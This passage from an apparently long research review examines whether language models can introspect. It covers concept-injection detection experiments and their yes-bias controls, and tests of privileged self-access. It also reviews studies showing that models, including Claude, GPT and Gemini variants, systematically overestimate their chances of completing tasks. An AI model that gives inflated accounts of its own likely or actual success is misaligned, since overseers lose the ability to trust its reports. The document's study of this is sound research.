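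These models were also much less consistent than Claude or Gemma 3 27B in their reluctance to report an injection. When there was no injection, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly named a position 3% of the time if the labels were letters in alphabetical order, but 87% if they were digits in a shuffled order. Each kind of label was tested on only 30 clean prompts, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. A model's criterion for reporting an injection can evidently depend on details of the question that have nothing to do with its internal state.

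### Noticing and naming

A model may detect an injection without being able to name the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this with 821 concepts in two very large open models. They left out incoherent replies and averaged their results over several injection strengths.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | 3.5 to 6 | 7 to 10 |
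| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Correct naming at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms in sham runs | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong names | 74.8% | 21.3% |

At many layers, some of this detection may come from a tendency to answer "yes" to questions framed this way, though not to questions in general. Lederman and Mahowald also did fairly few sham runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama, at 95% confidence.

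Naming a concept doesn't seem to be a stricter version of detecting it, though a higher threshold for naming would also explain the gap between the two. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen's detection rate barely changed, but it mentioned the concept much less often if they had injected it in the middle or later layers. Wrong names also came earlier, about 12 words into the reply, compared with about 15 words for right names when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, then guess. On this view, a model names the concept correctly mostly because the injection keeps pushing it towards the word while it writes.

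The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concepts, but this is weaker evidence for this view than it appears. The judge had instructions to count any closely related word as correct, so the wrong guesses could not include near misses. The low rate of correct naming is more convincing, because it counts near misses as correct.

Naming an injected concept can also be easier than detecting it. Macar and colleagues sometimes began Gemma's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and was about to name it. Gemma then named the right concept 57.7% of the time on a set of 100 concepts. When it answered freely, it claimed to detect only 39.5% of the injections. Which threshold is lower therefore depends on how the experimenter prompts the model.

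A model may also name an injected concept correctly without knowing what it is. If it says "apple" after most injections, it will occasionally be right because the injected concept is "apple", but it would have given the same answer if the concept had been "bread". Under Williamson's principle, the correct answer isn't knowledge if injections of other concepts count as similar cases. A stronger injection would then help only if it changed what the model says in those cases.

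### When the injection is too strong

At high strengths, the injected concept takes over the reply. Lindsey found that a strong injection of "dust" made the model describe a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. After an injection of "vegetables", it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even stronger injections often produced garbled text. Lederman and Mahowald found that coherence fell as strength rose in both models they tested, and that Llama almost never gave a coherent reply at strength 11.

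Macar and colleagues found that the combined rate of detecting and naming the concept was highest at strength 4. The noisy-threshold model doesn't predict this. The curve that fits Gemma's detection rates at strengths 2 and 4 implies a detection rate of 94% at strength 8. If Gemma named the right concept in even half of those cases, its combined rate would be 47%, which is higher than its detection rate at strength 4.

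More noise would not explain the decline. If σ grew so quickly with strength that the readings became useless, the chance of a "yes" would fall towards 50%, but never below it while the strength was above the criterion. Incoherence needs a separate explanation, probably that the injection disrupts the process that produces the reply.

How experimenters score incoherent replies changes the shape of the curve. If they count them as "no", as Macar and colleagues do, then

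detection rate = P(coherent) × P("yes" given a coherent reply).

Suppose only 40% of replies at a given strength are coherent, and 94% of those are "yes". The detection rate is 38% if the experimenter counts incoherent replies as failures to detect the concept, but 94% if the experimenter excludes them, as Lederman and Mahowald do. Excluding them also has a drawback, because the remaining replies probably come disproportionately from the concepts that affect the model least.

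A model's failure to report a strongly implanted concept doesn't contradict Williamson's principle, because being outside the margin for error is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. Similarly, someone with severe hypothermia is far from the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold, but may be too confused to say they feel cold.

The model may not report some concepts reliably at any strength. If "Monuments" suppresses Gemma's gates very weakly, the strength needed for a report might also make the reply incoherent.

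### Can distance explain the differences between concepts?

Someone who wanted to defend the noisy-threshold model could say that at strength 4 "Trees" is simply further from the boundary than "Monuments", measured by the evidence that reaches the part of the model that decides the answer. The results on gate heads make this plausible. Let k be the amount of evidence that a concept provides per unit of strength. The chance of a "yes" is then

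P(yes) = Φ((ks − c) / σ).

If we can choose k separately for each concept, however, this formula will fit any detection rates at strength 4, so the claim that errors cluster near the boundary can never turn out false. We would give trees a large k because Gemma detects it often, and then explain the frequent detection by the large k.

We can test the formula by estimating k at one strength and using it to predict detection rates at others. Suppose the criterion is 3σ above zero, which would make false alarms very rare. Since Gemma detects Trees 97% of the time at strength 4, it should detect it about 29% of the time at strength 2 and 4% at strength 1. A concept that it detects 30% of the time at strength 4 should reach about 97% at strength 8, at least among coherent replies. It would count against the formula if many concepts stayed at 30% as strength increased, or jumped from 0% to 100%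 over a small range of strengths.

A stricter test would estimate k without using any reports, for example from the signal-to-noise ratio of each injection. Macar and colleagues predicted 44% of the variation in detection from the concept vectors alone, for concepts left out of the fitting. This suggests a good part of the difference lies in the vectors. But they fitted the prediction to the detection rates of other concepts, so it might reflect either how far an injection is from the boundary or how strongly it pushes the model towards "yes".

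The measure of distance would also have to work for both a vector and its reverse. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected fairly often, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected both the difference and its reverse. In 23.3% of the pairs, both injections led to detection. A detector with one fixed set of weights and a single threshold couldn't do this, because reversing an injection reverses its effect on the detector's reading. The signal-to-noise ratio meets this requirement because it is the same for a vector and its reverse, but nobody appears to have checked whether it predicts which concepts a model will report.

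## Do such reports track the internal state or something simpler?

Adding a vector to a model's activations disturbs everything the model computes afterwards, including its answers to questions unrelated to injections. If the disturbance alone makes "yes" more likely, "yes" answers will increase with injection strength along the same S-shaped curve that a noisy threshold produces. The width of that curve would not be a margin for error in self-knowledge, because the model would give the same answers whatever the question was about.

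### A "yes" to any question

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 32 layers. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a particular sentence, such as "The door opens slowly". They then added a concept vector to that sentence's tokens and asked whether the model had detected anything. They recorded the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO" instead of sampling a reply. This difference was −3.96 without an injection, and they counted a detection whenever an injection raised it, even if "NO" still had the higher logit.

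By this measure, the model detected 97.3% of injections at the first layer and the highest strength, 5. But the average rise there was 3.19, which still left "NO" ahead by 0.77. With "YES" and "NO" as the only options, the probability of "YES" rose from about 2% to about 32%, so a model that always gave its top answer would typically have denied detecting anything.

Hahami and colleagues then injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At the same layer and strength, the difference rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the changes for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by an average of −0.01. At later layers, injections moved both kinds of answer slightly towards "NO". The model's answers about injections therefore showed no sign of detection, because injections shifted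 its answers to unrelated questions by almost the same amount. Sham runs alone would not have revealed this problem, since d′ would have been above zero for either kind of question.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), Hahami, Sinha and Jain later interpreted a very similar result the opposite way. Their control question is whether 1 + 1 = 3, and the correlation between the model's answers to it and its answers about injections is again 0.999. They conclude that the model's "yes" answers reflect genuine sensitivity to the injection, partly because the control signal averaged close to zero. The earlier interpretation seems right, because if the model's answer about arithmetic rises and falls with its answer about injections, there is reason to doubt that the answer about injections is really about them.

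The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* extends the comparison to 14 open models. On average, injections moved the detection question about as far towards "yes" as the factual ones (a difference of 0.013 logits). The difference varied widely between models, from 4.14 logits in favour of detection in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to 2.83 against it in one with 32 billion. The post suggests that injections mostly make models less sure of any answer, which pulls the logits for "yes" and "no" closer together. This would move a question that models confidently answer "no" towards "yes". It would also explain why "Is the Earth round?" moved towards "no" in several models.

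In another test from the post, the experimenter injected one concept, such as "masquerades", and asked the model about another, such as "oceans". None of the 14 models moved significantly further towards "yes" when asked about the injected concept than when asked about a different one. A commenter who had run similar experiments objected that the experimenter left the injection on while the model answered, which adds noise. Switching it off before the answer would also stop the vector from directly prompting the concept's name. The objection is a good reason to redo the tests, but it can't explain the result for Llama 3.1 8B, because Hahami and colleagues injected only at the sentence and not while the model was answering.

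### Did Claude have the same bias?

Lindsey had already checked whether injecting concept vectors made Claude more likely to say "yes" regardless of the question. He injected the same concept vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and Claude did not say "yes" more often.

The control is reassuring but incomplete, because the experimenter counted answers instead of measuring logits. Suppose an injection raises "yes" by 4 logits on every question. On a factual question where "no" leads by 10, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, so an experimenter would probably never see a "yes". On a question about injected thoughts where "no" leads by only 2, the probability rises from 12% to 88%. A fairer control would use questions on which "no" initially leads by the same amount as it does on questions about injections.

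If an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it may reply "I am thinking about love" without having recognised anything. Lindsey therefore requires that the report be accurate, that it depend causally on the state, and that the model have registered the state internally before reporting it. He chose a yes-or-no question because he reasoned that a tendency to say "love" can't by itself produce a "yes", so a "yes" needs some further step. The results for Llama 3.1 8B weaken that inference, since an injection made "yes" more likely in that model without any sign of such a step. Lindsey acknowledges that he did not directly demonstrate that models register the state internally.

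A general push towards "yes" also wouldn't explain how Claude named the right concept on about 20% of trials. But the injection could explain it by making the model more likely to write that word. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested this explanation on Gemma 3 27B. Under the same injections, they asked either about injected thoughts or for the first word that came to mind. Gemma gave the concept's exact name on 31.3% of trials when asked about thoughts and 3.3% when asked for a word. The injections also never turned a correct "no" into a "yes" on 100 factual questions. Neither explanation therefore accounts for Gemma's reports very well, although the factual questions again only show whether the answer changed. In the other four models for which they could make the comparison, asking about thoughts gave no advantage over asking for a word.

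### Which injection is stronger?

A better question is one that a model can't answer correctly just by being pushed towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues added the same concept vector to two sentences at different strengths and had Llama 3.1 8B complete the statement "The sentence with the stronger injected thought is SENTENCE", comparing the logits of "1" and "2". They then swapped the strengths and repeated the test, which cancels any preference for one position or for the content of one sentence.

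For injections at layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time when the strengths were 3 and 7, and 73% when they were 2 and 6. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was lower for strengths of 3 and 5 than for 3 and 7, so a bigger difference was easier to judge.

In a related task, the model had to identify which of ten sentences a concept had been injected into. Its accuracy reached 88% with injection at layer 2 and a strength of 5, compared with 10% for guessing. For some concepts, such as "Origami", it was right every time at the best layer and strength.

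The comparison of strengths is probably the cleanest available measure of how far apart two internal states must be before a model can tell them apart. Unlike a yes-or-no report, a comparison doesn't depend on where the model's criterion is. Let the strengths be s₁ and s₂, with s₁ the larger, and let each reading equal the strength plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The model is right when the first reading is higher. The difference between the readings has a mean of s₁ − s₂ and a standard deviation of σ√2, so

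P(correct) = Φ((s₁ − s₂) / (σ√2)).

A model that rarely reports injections and one that reports them constantly would do equally well if their readings were equally precise.

Solving for σ gives the noise in units of injection strength. A similar calculation for the ten-sentence task assumes that the model picks the highest of ten readings.

| Injections at layer 3 | Accuracy from guessing | Measured accuracy | Implied σ |
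|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in one sentence, 3 in the other | 50% | 83% | 3.0 |
| 6 in one sentence, 2 in the other | 50% | 73% | 4.6 |
| 5 in one of ten sentences, 0 in the rest | 10% | 76% | 2.2 |

With a σ of 3.0, two strengths would have to differ by almost 10 for the model to choose wrongly only 1% of the time. That is an extrapolation, since the largest difference in the comparison task was 4.

The largest of the three estimates is about twice the smallest, though they should agree if strength is a good measure of distance and the noise is constant. The first two rows are the hardest to reconcile, because the difference in strength is 4 in both. People usually find a fixed difference harder to notice when both quantities are larger, but this model did the reverse. Its readings probably don't rise in proportion to strength. If so, no single margin applies across the whole scale, which Williamson's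 account allows. Like Gemma's detection rates, these figures pool different concepts, so σ isn't a good estimate of the noise for any one concept.

The layer of the injection matters even more than its strength. For injections at layers 15 to 30, accuracy in the comparison averaged 47%, no better than guessing. Hahami and colleagues investigated why by injecting a concept at layer 2 into one of five sentences. On every trial, the attention of all 32 heads in the next layer rose most at the injected sentence. The correct answer then took many layers to form. When they converted the model's intermediate activations into predictions, accuracy was 28% at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, with 20% expected from guessing. The injected vector also faded as later layers processed it. A late injection leaves too few layers for the answer to form, so an injection of the same strength can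 be easy to report at layer 3 and impossible at layer 20.

Because the injected sentence attracts attention, the model may still be doing something simpler, such as naming whichever sentence attracts the most attention, regardless of the question. Hahami and colleagues could have tested this by asking which sentence had the weaker injection, or which was shorter, much as the question about breathing underwater tested the yes-or-no reports, but they did not. They also subtracted the model's preference for one position before scoring, so the 83% measures the information in its logits, and its actual answers might have been less accurate.

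### Injections and other oddities

Even a model whose "yes" depends on the injection may be reporting only that something is odd. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this by adding trials in which they manipulated the prompt instead of the activations. For example, they added text telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

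Singh and colleagues first gave models two possible answers, an injected thought or no intervention. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected a fair share of real injections and rarely raised false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also classified manipulated prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added a manipulated prompt as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose an injected thought, while Gemma mostly chose no intervention. Qwen2.5 72B rarely reported an intervention in either version. None of the three models reliably distinguished injected thoughts from manipulated prompts.

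The version with two answers is weak evidence, because the models had no way to report a manipulated prompt. A person told that they are obsessed with bread, and allowed to answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", might reasonably choose "injected thought". The failure with three answers is stronger evidence, but Gemma and Qwen rarely reported any manipulation, so there was little chance to see whether they could tell an injected thought from a manipulated prompt. The results were also sensitive to wording and to the order of the options.

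Detecting an internally caused anomaly is arguably already a form of access to an internal state. The text is identical in an injection run and its sham run, so if a model's reports differ between the two, the difference must come from its activations. Lederman and Mahowald take a similar view, counting the detection that remains after they control for a push towards "yes" as evidence of introspection.

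Singh and colleagues accept that the text alone can't separate injections from shams, but they don't think this is enough to show introspection. A model also relies on its activations when it classifies a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the term for a second process that takes the model's own processing as its subject and can fail separately from it, for example by assigning the wrong confidence to a correct answer. To establish such a process, they argue, researchers need evidence about the mechanism as well as behaviour. They consider even the detailed account of Gemma's gates in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compatible with ordinary anomaly detection.

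The reply seems good enough for measuring a margin, provided the experimenter is careful about which condition the model is reporting. The condition "something unusual is happening in my processing" has a boundary and can have a margin. "Someone has injected a thought" is a narrower claim. If a model would also say this after an odd prompt, when no thought had been injected, its true reports may not be knowledge, however strong the injection is, because the model confuses two causes.

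### Seen or injected?

A model that accepts images can confuse an injected concept with an object in the image. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave each model an image and asked it to name the main object, say whether anyone had injected a thought, and name the thought. They set the injection strength as a fraction of the length of the existing activations.

With a blank grey image and an injection strength of 0.2, Gemma 3 27B reported 44.7% of injections. On 34.7% of trials it also named the concept correctly without claiming to see it. It falsely reported an injection in only 3 of 972 runs without one. But in 22.7% of the injection runs it listed the concept as an object in the picture. This never happened at a strength of 0.1, and it happened 51% of the time at 0.4.

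Increasing the strength moves the activations away from the boundary between no concept and some concept, but it also makes Gemma more likely to mistake the concept for something in the image. A margin around that boundary can't account for this mistake.

Showing Gemma a picture of something unrelated to the injected concept made its reports much worse. It reported only 15.3% of injections, and the rate of fully correct reports fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. To find where the interference arose, the experimenters replaced the picture's activations with those of the grey image from a chosen layer onwards. Starting at layer 15 restored the correct reports, but starting at layer 25 did not.

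Concepts injected at the image's tokens were even harder to recognise as injections. In one of the model's middle layers, Gemma reported seeing the concept on 47% to 49% of trials and reported an injection on at most 2%. With random vectors at the same tokens, it reported an injection on up to 46% of trials. Gemma could evidently detect a disturbance there, but usually treated a meaningful one as part of the picture. When the experimenters used such injections on ordinary photographs and asked only for a caption, 87% of the captions mentioned the injected object, which was not in the photograph.

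The wording of the prompt also changed the results. Asking about the injection before asking about the image reduced fully correct reports from 34.7% to zero. Adding a vector associated with answering "yes" at a later layer raised the rate to 38.7%, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. The information had therefore been present, but the model's threshold for reporting it was too high. With a different introduction, the same vector produced more "yes" answers but few additional correct reports, because Gemma still attributed the concept to the picture. With another wording, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures of objects, naming associations such as "temptation" for an apple.

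Lindsey's results for Claude were more encouraging. When he injected a concept over the tokens of a sentence, the models could both copy out the sentence and report the concept, and all of them did so well above chance. Judging by the six models that accept images, this ability doesn't extend reliably to pictures.

### Would an outside observer do as well?

Even a report that closely follows an internal state may rest on evidence available to everyone. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan had Google's Gemini write a sentence and then say whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Gemini could sometimes answer correctly by judging how creative the sentence was. They counted this as a lightweight form of introspection because the temperature influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced the report.

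Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that was in their mouth while they slept, and announces that they have a fever. Under their stricter definition, a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Four GPT and Gemini models failed this test for temperature. They nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence on request and a low one after a "factual" sentence. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence.

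*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that models can pass such a test. The researchers trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as an answer's second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained a different model to predict the first model's answers, using the same data. Llama 3.1 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting its own behaviour than GPT-4o was at predicting Llama's, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed accordingly. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out its answer internally and then read the feature off that answer. Self-prediction failed for long outputs such as stories.

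The outside observer in that experiment was a very different model, which may have been at a disadvantage for other reasons. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used closer relatives, including copies of a model that differ only in their random starting values. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical, or which word came next, and compared the answers with the probabilities that each model assigned to the text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict. But these models weren't trained to predict their own behavior, so the result doesn't directly contradict Binder and colleagues.

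The experiment in which models labelled sentences by their own activations has a similar weakness. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could predict such labels about as well as the language model did, using only the activations that represent the input before the first layer. They also derived labels from a probe trained on randomly shuffled moral judgements, so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. It had probably been judging the morality of the sentences instead of reading its own state.

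*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) applied the stricter standard to models' control of their activations. Each model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn it received a score calculated from a probe on its activations. It had to raise the score without knowing what the score measured, so an observer reading the conversation could not have worked out the target. Four open models showed no reliable control, and the few significant effects were small and inconsistent.

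Injection experiments can more easily show that a report depends on the model's internal state. A reader who sees only the two sentences in the strength comparison will be right half the time, so Llama's 83% accuracy must come from information inside the model. Self-reports such as "I know this" are harder to attribute to the internal state because the text of a question reveals a good deal about its difficulty. In Kadavath and colleagues' experiment on predicting correct answers, the part specific to each model was only a few percentage points.

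If a model does no better than an outside observer, its reports can still have a margin for error, but the margin isn't specific to self-knowledge. Suppose a program that reads only the question can estimate the model's success rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the model's own estimate has the same error, both need a margin of about 23 points to place the rate on the wrong side of a boundary only 1% of the time. That margin reflects how well difficulty can be judged from the question, just as Mr Magoo's reflects how well he can see a tree.

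Now suppose the model's error is 8 points, because it combines the evidence in the question with private information in the best possible way. If the errors in the two sources are independent, the error σ in the private information satisfies

1/8² = 1/10² + 1/σ²,

which makes σ about 13 points. The model's reports become reliable 19 points from the boundary, but with private information alone it would need 31. An experimenter who measured only the 19 would be crediting the model's self-knowledge with precision that comes mostly from the question.

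## Can models predict success on tasks near the limit of their ability?

Models have done this poorly so far. In experiments on programming and other computer tasks, they nearly always overestimated their chances of success, although most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. A margin for error could explain mistakes about borderline tasks, but models have also been confident about tasks they never completed.

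### The limit is a range of tasks

A model's success rate usually falls gradually as tasks get harder, so the limit of its ability is a range of tasks on which it succeeds only some of the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

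To estimate these horizons, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t and the model succeeds with probability p, the curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β ln(h / t),

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 80%, the left side is ln 4, so the 80% horizon is shorter than h by a factor of 4^(1/β). The 20% horizon is longer than h by the same factor.

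tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The factor is about 5.5, which puts the 20% horizon at about 12.5 hours. The range from 80% to 20% therefore runs from tasks that take a person less than half an hour to tasks that take more than a working day.

For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes and the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Task length therefore grew at least fivefold as the success rate fell from 80% to 50%, and this range excludes the further decline below 50%. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that finding a model's limit requires tasks it fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 completed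 some of METR's hardest tasks, and the confidence interval for its 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

How long a task takes people is only a rough guide to how close it is to a model's limit. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If those results reflect its true success rates, a GPT-5 with perfect self-knowledge could correctly forecast at least five-sixths of its attempts, even though the tasks are close to its 50% horizon. Some of the tasks with consistent results were probably borderline, though, since a model with a true success rate of 90% on a task would pass all six runs 53% of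 the time.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. It also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. In this range, a small change in a model's success rate would change its 80% horizon a lot. GPT-5's 80% horizon, 25 minutes, falls within it.

The limit also depends on the kind of work. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. For its November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks models can handle are much shorter in real research at OpenAI than on benchmarks. To forecast its own success, a model therefore has to judge the kind of task as well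 as its length.

### Forecasts before the attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that no model could solve a task before estimating its chances of success. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake.

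Every model still overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so they tended to give higher estimates to the tasks they solved than to those they failed. More capable Llama and GPT models were no less overconfident than weaker ones, but overconfidence fell steadily from the least to the most capable Claude model. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), so current models may do better.

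*Blind Spots* compares a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones on tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal. The tasks come from two sets, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each average prediction below is the success rate plus the gap the paper reports.

| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Average prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
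| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

The predictions reflect differences in task difficulty much better than differences in ability between models. All three models predicted less success on the harder set, and their predictions fell by roughly 80% to 90% as much as their success rates did. But on TBLite, the models' predictions differed by only 9 points, while their success rates differed by 31.

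The two small models are useful to compare because Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. The training raised its success rate on TBLite by 13 points, but its average prediction was 3 points lower. If the predictions were based on the model's own ability, we would expect them to have risen too. Predictions based on how hard the tasks were, without regard to which model would attempt them, would show a similar pattern.

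### What experience of failure changes

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from their failures. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it was told whether its program was correct, and its earlier attempts stayed in the conversation. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

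Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to be more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1's predictions and acceptance rate hardly changed, and its average profit stayed close to zero. Every model continued to predict success more than half the time, even though it had failed on half the tasks.

Higher profits need not mean better self-knowledge. If a model accepts a share H of the contracts it can fulfil and a share F of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is

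(H − F) / 2.

Suppose a model's sensitivity (d′), its ability to distinguish contracts it can fulfil from those it can't, is about 1. If it accepts 98% of the contracts it can fulfil and 86% of the others, it earns 6 cents per contract. If it becomes stricter and accepts only 69% of the first kind and 31% of the second, it earns 19 cents, although its sensitivity is about the same. Sonnet 3.5 seems to have improved because failure made it more cautious, since its AUROC, another measure of how well it distinguishes the two kinds, didn't rise with experience.

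The models' decisions closely followed their stated confidence. Each model accepted contracts when its estimate was above a threshold and declined the rest, and the threshold was usually higher than the 50% at which a contract breaks even. Barkan and colleagues take this as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. However, each model wrote its estimate just before its decision in the same reply, so it may only have been keeping the decision consistent with the number. Asking for the estimate and the decision in separate conversations would be a better test.

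### Confidence during a task

A model should be able to predict its success more accurately as it works and learns more about the task. To test this, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repair tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success again after every action, such as running a command.

All of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and GPT-4o was the only model that became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to complete, which at first improved their AUROC. But their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and late in the task their AUROC was lower than at the start. AUROC improved for most of the OpenAI models. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

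Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a different trend. They had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, and had a separate copy of each model estimate the chance of success. The copy could read files but not run code. It made its estimate from the task alone before the attempt, from the work so far during it, or from the finished changes afterwards.

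| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the attempt, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

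Confidence fell during the attempt by about the same amount whether the task ended in success or failure. The lower estimates were therefore closer to the truth on average, but they were little help in identifying which attempts were going wrong. Claude eventually became underconfident.

Kaddour and colleagues' results may differ from Barkan and colleagues' because Barkan and colleagues had models rate work they were doing themselves, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh copy of a model look for signs of confusion in another copy's unfinished work. The models and tasks also differed.

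Estimates made before the attempt tended to distinguish successes from failures better than ordinary reviews of the finished work did. The AUROC was 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. None of these differences is statistically significant, and all three would point the same way one time in four even if the two kinds of estimate were equally good. But the reviewer should have had a large advantage, because the forecast also has to allow for chance in how the attempt turns out. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, the model's estimate rose from 45% before the attempt to 82% after it saw the code, but the code failed.

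Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates but may not have improved its judgement. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 points on failed ones, as they would if it had only become stricter. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points and Claude's by 8 and 16, so these models may have become better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, though neither result is statistically significant.

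### Do the errors stop at the limit?

The average gap between a model's predicted and actual success rates can't show whether it misjudges only borderline tasks. Suppose a test has 30 tasks that a model never completes, 40 that it completes half the time and 30 that it always completes. The three invented models below all succeed 50% of the time and predict 70% on average.

| Model | Prediction on impossible tasks | Prediction on borderline tasks | Prediction on easy tasks |
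|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| C | 29% | 79% | 100% |

Model A is wrong only about tasks near the limit of its ability. Its errors are all in one direction, which suggests a misplaced threshold for predicting success more than noise. Model B is wrong only about impossible tasks, and model C overestimates its success on borderline and impossible tasks by the same amount.

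In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts put it below 30%. But as with confident hallucinations, some of these failures may have been bad luck on tasks that the model usually completes.

A very large average gap limits which tasks could have produced it. On a task with a success rate of at least 20%, an estimate can be at most 80 points too high. If Gemini's 55-point gap after the attempt came only from tasks with success rates between 20% and 80%, at least 69% of the tasks would have to be in that range. This is possible, but METR found mixed results on only about a third of tasks near GPT-5's horizon.

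*Blind Spots* provides stronger evidence because it also reports how many tasks each model never completed. Qwen3.5-9B completed 56.2% of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks at least once in 32 attempts, and its predicted chance of success averaged about 63% across all the tasks. Its predictions for the tasks it never completed must therefore have averaged at least 15%, even if it predicted 100% for all the others. If its predictions for the others averaged a more realistic 80%, the average for the tasks it never completed was about 40%.

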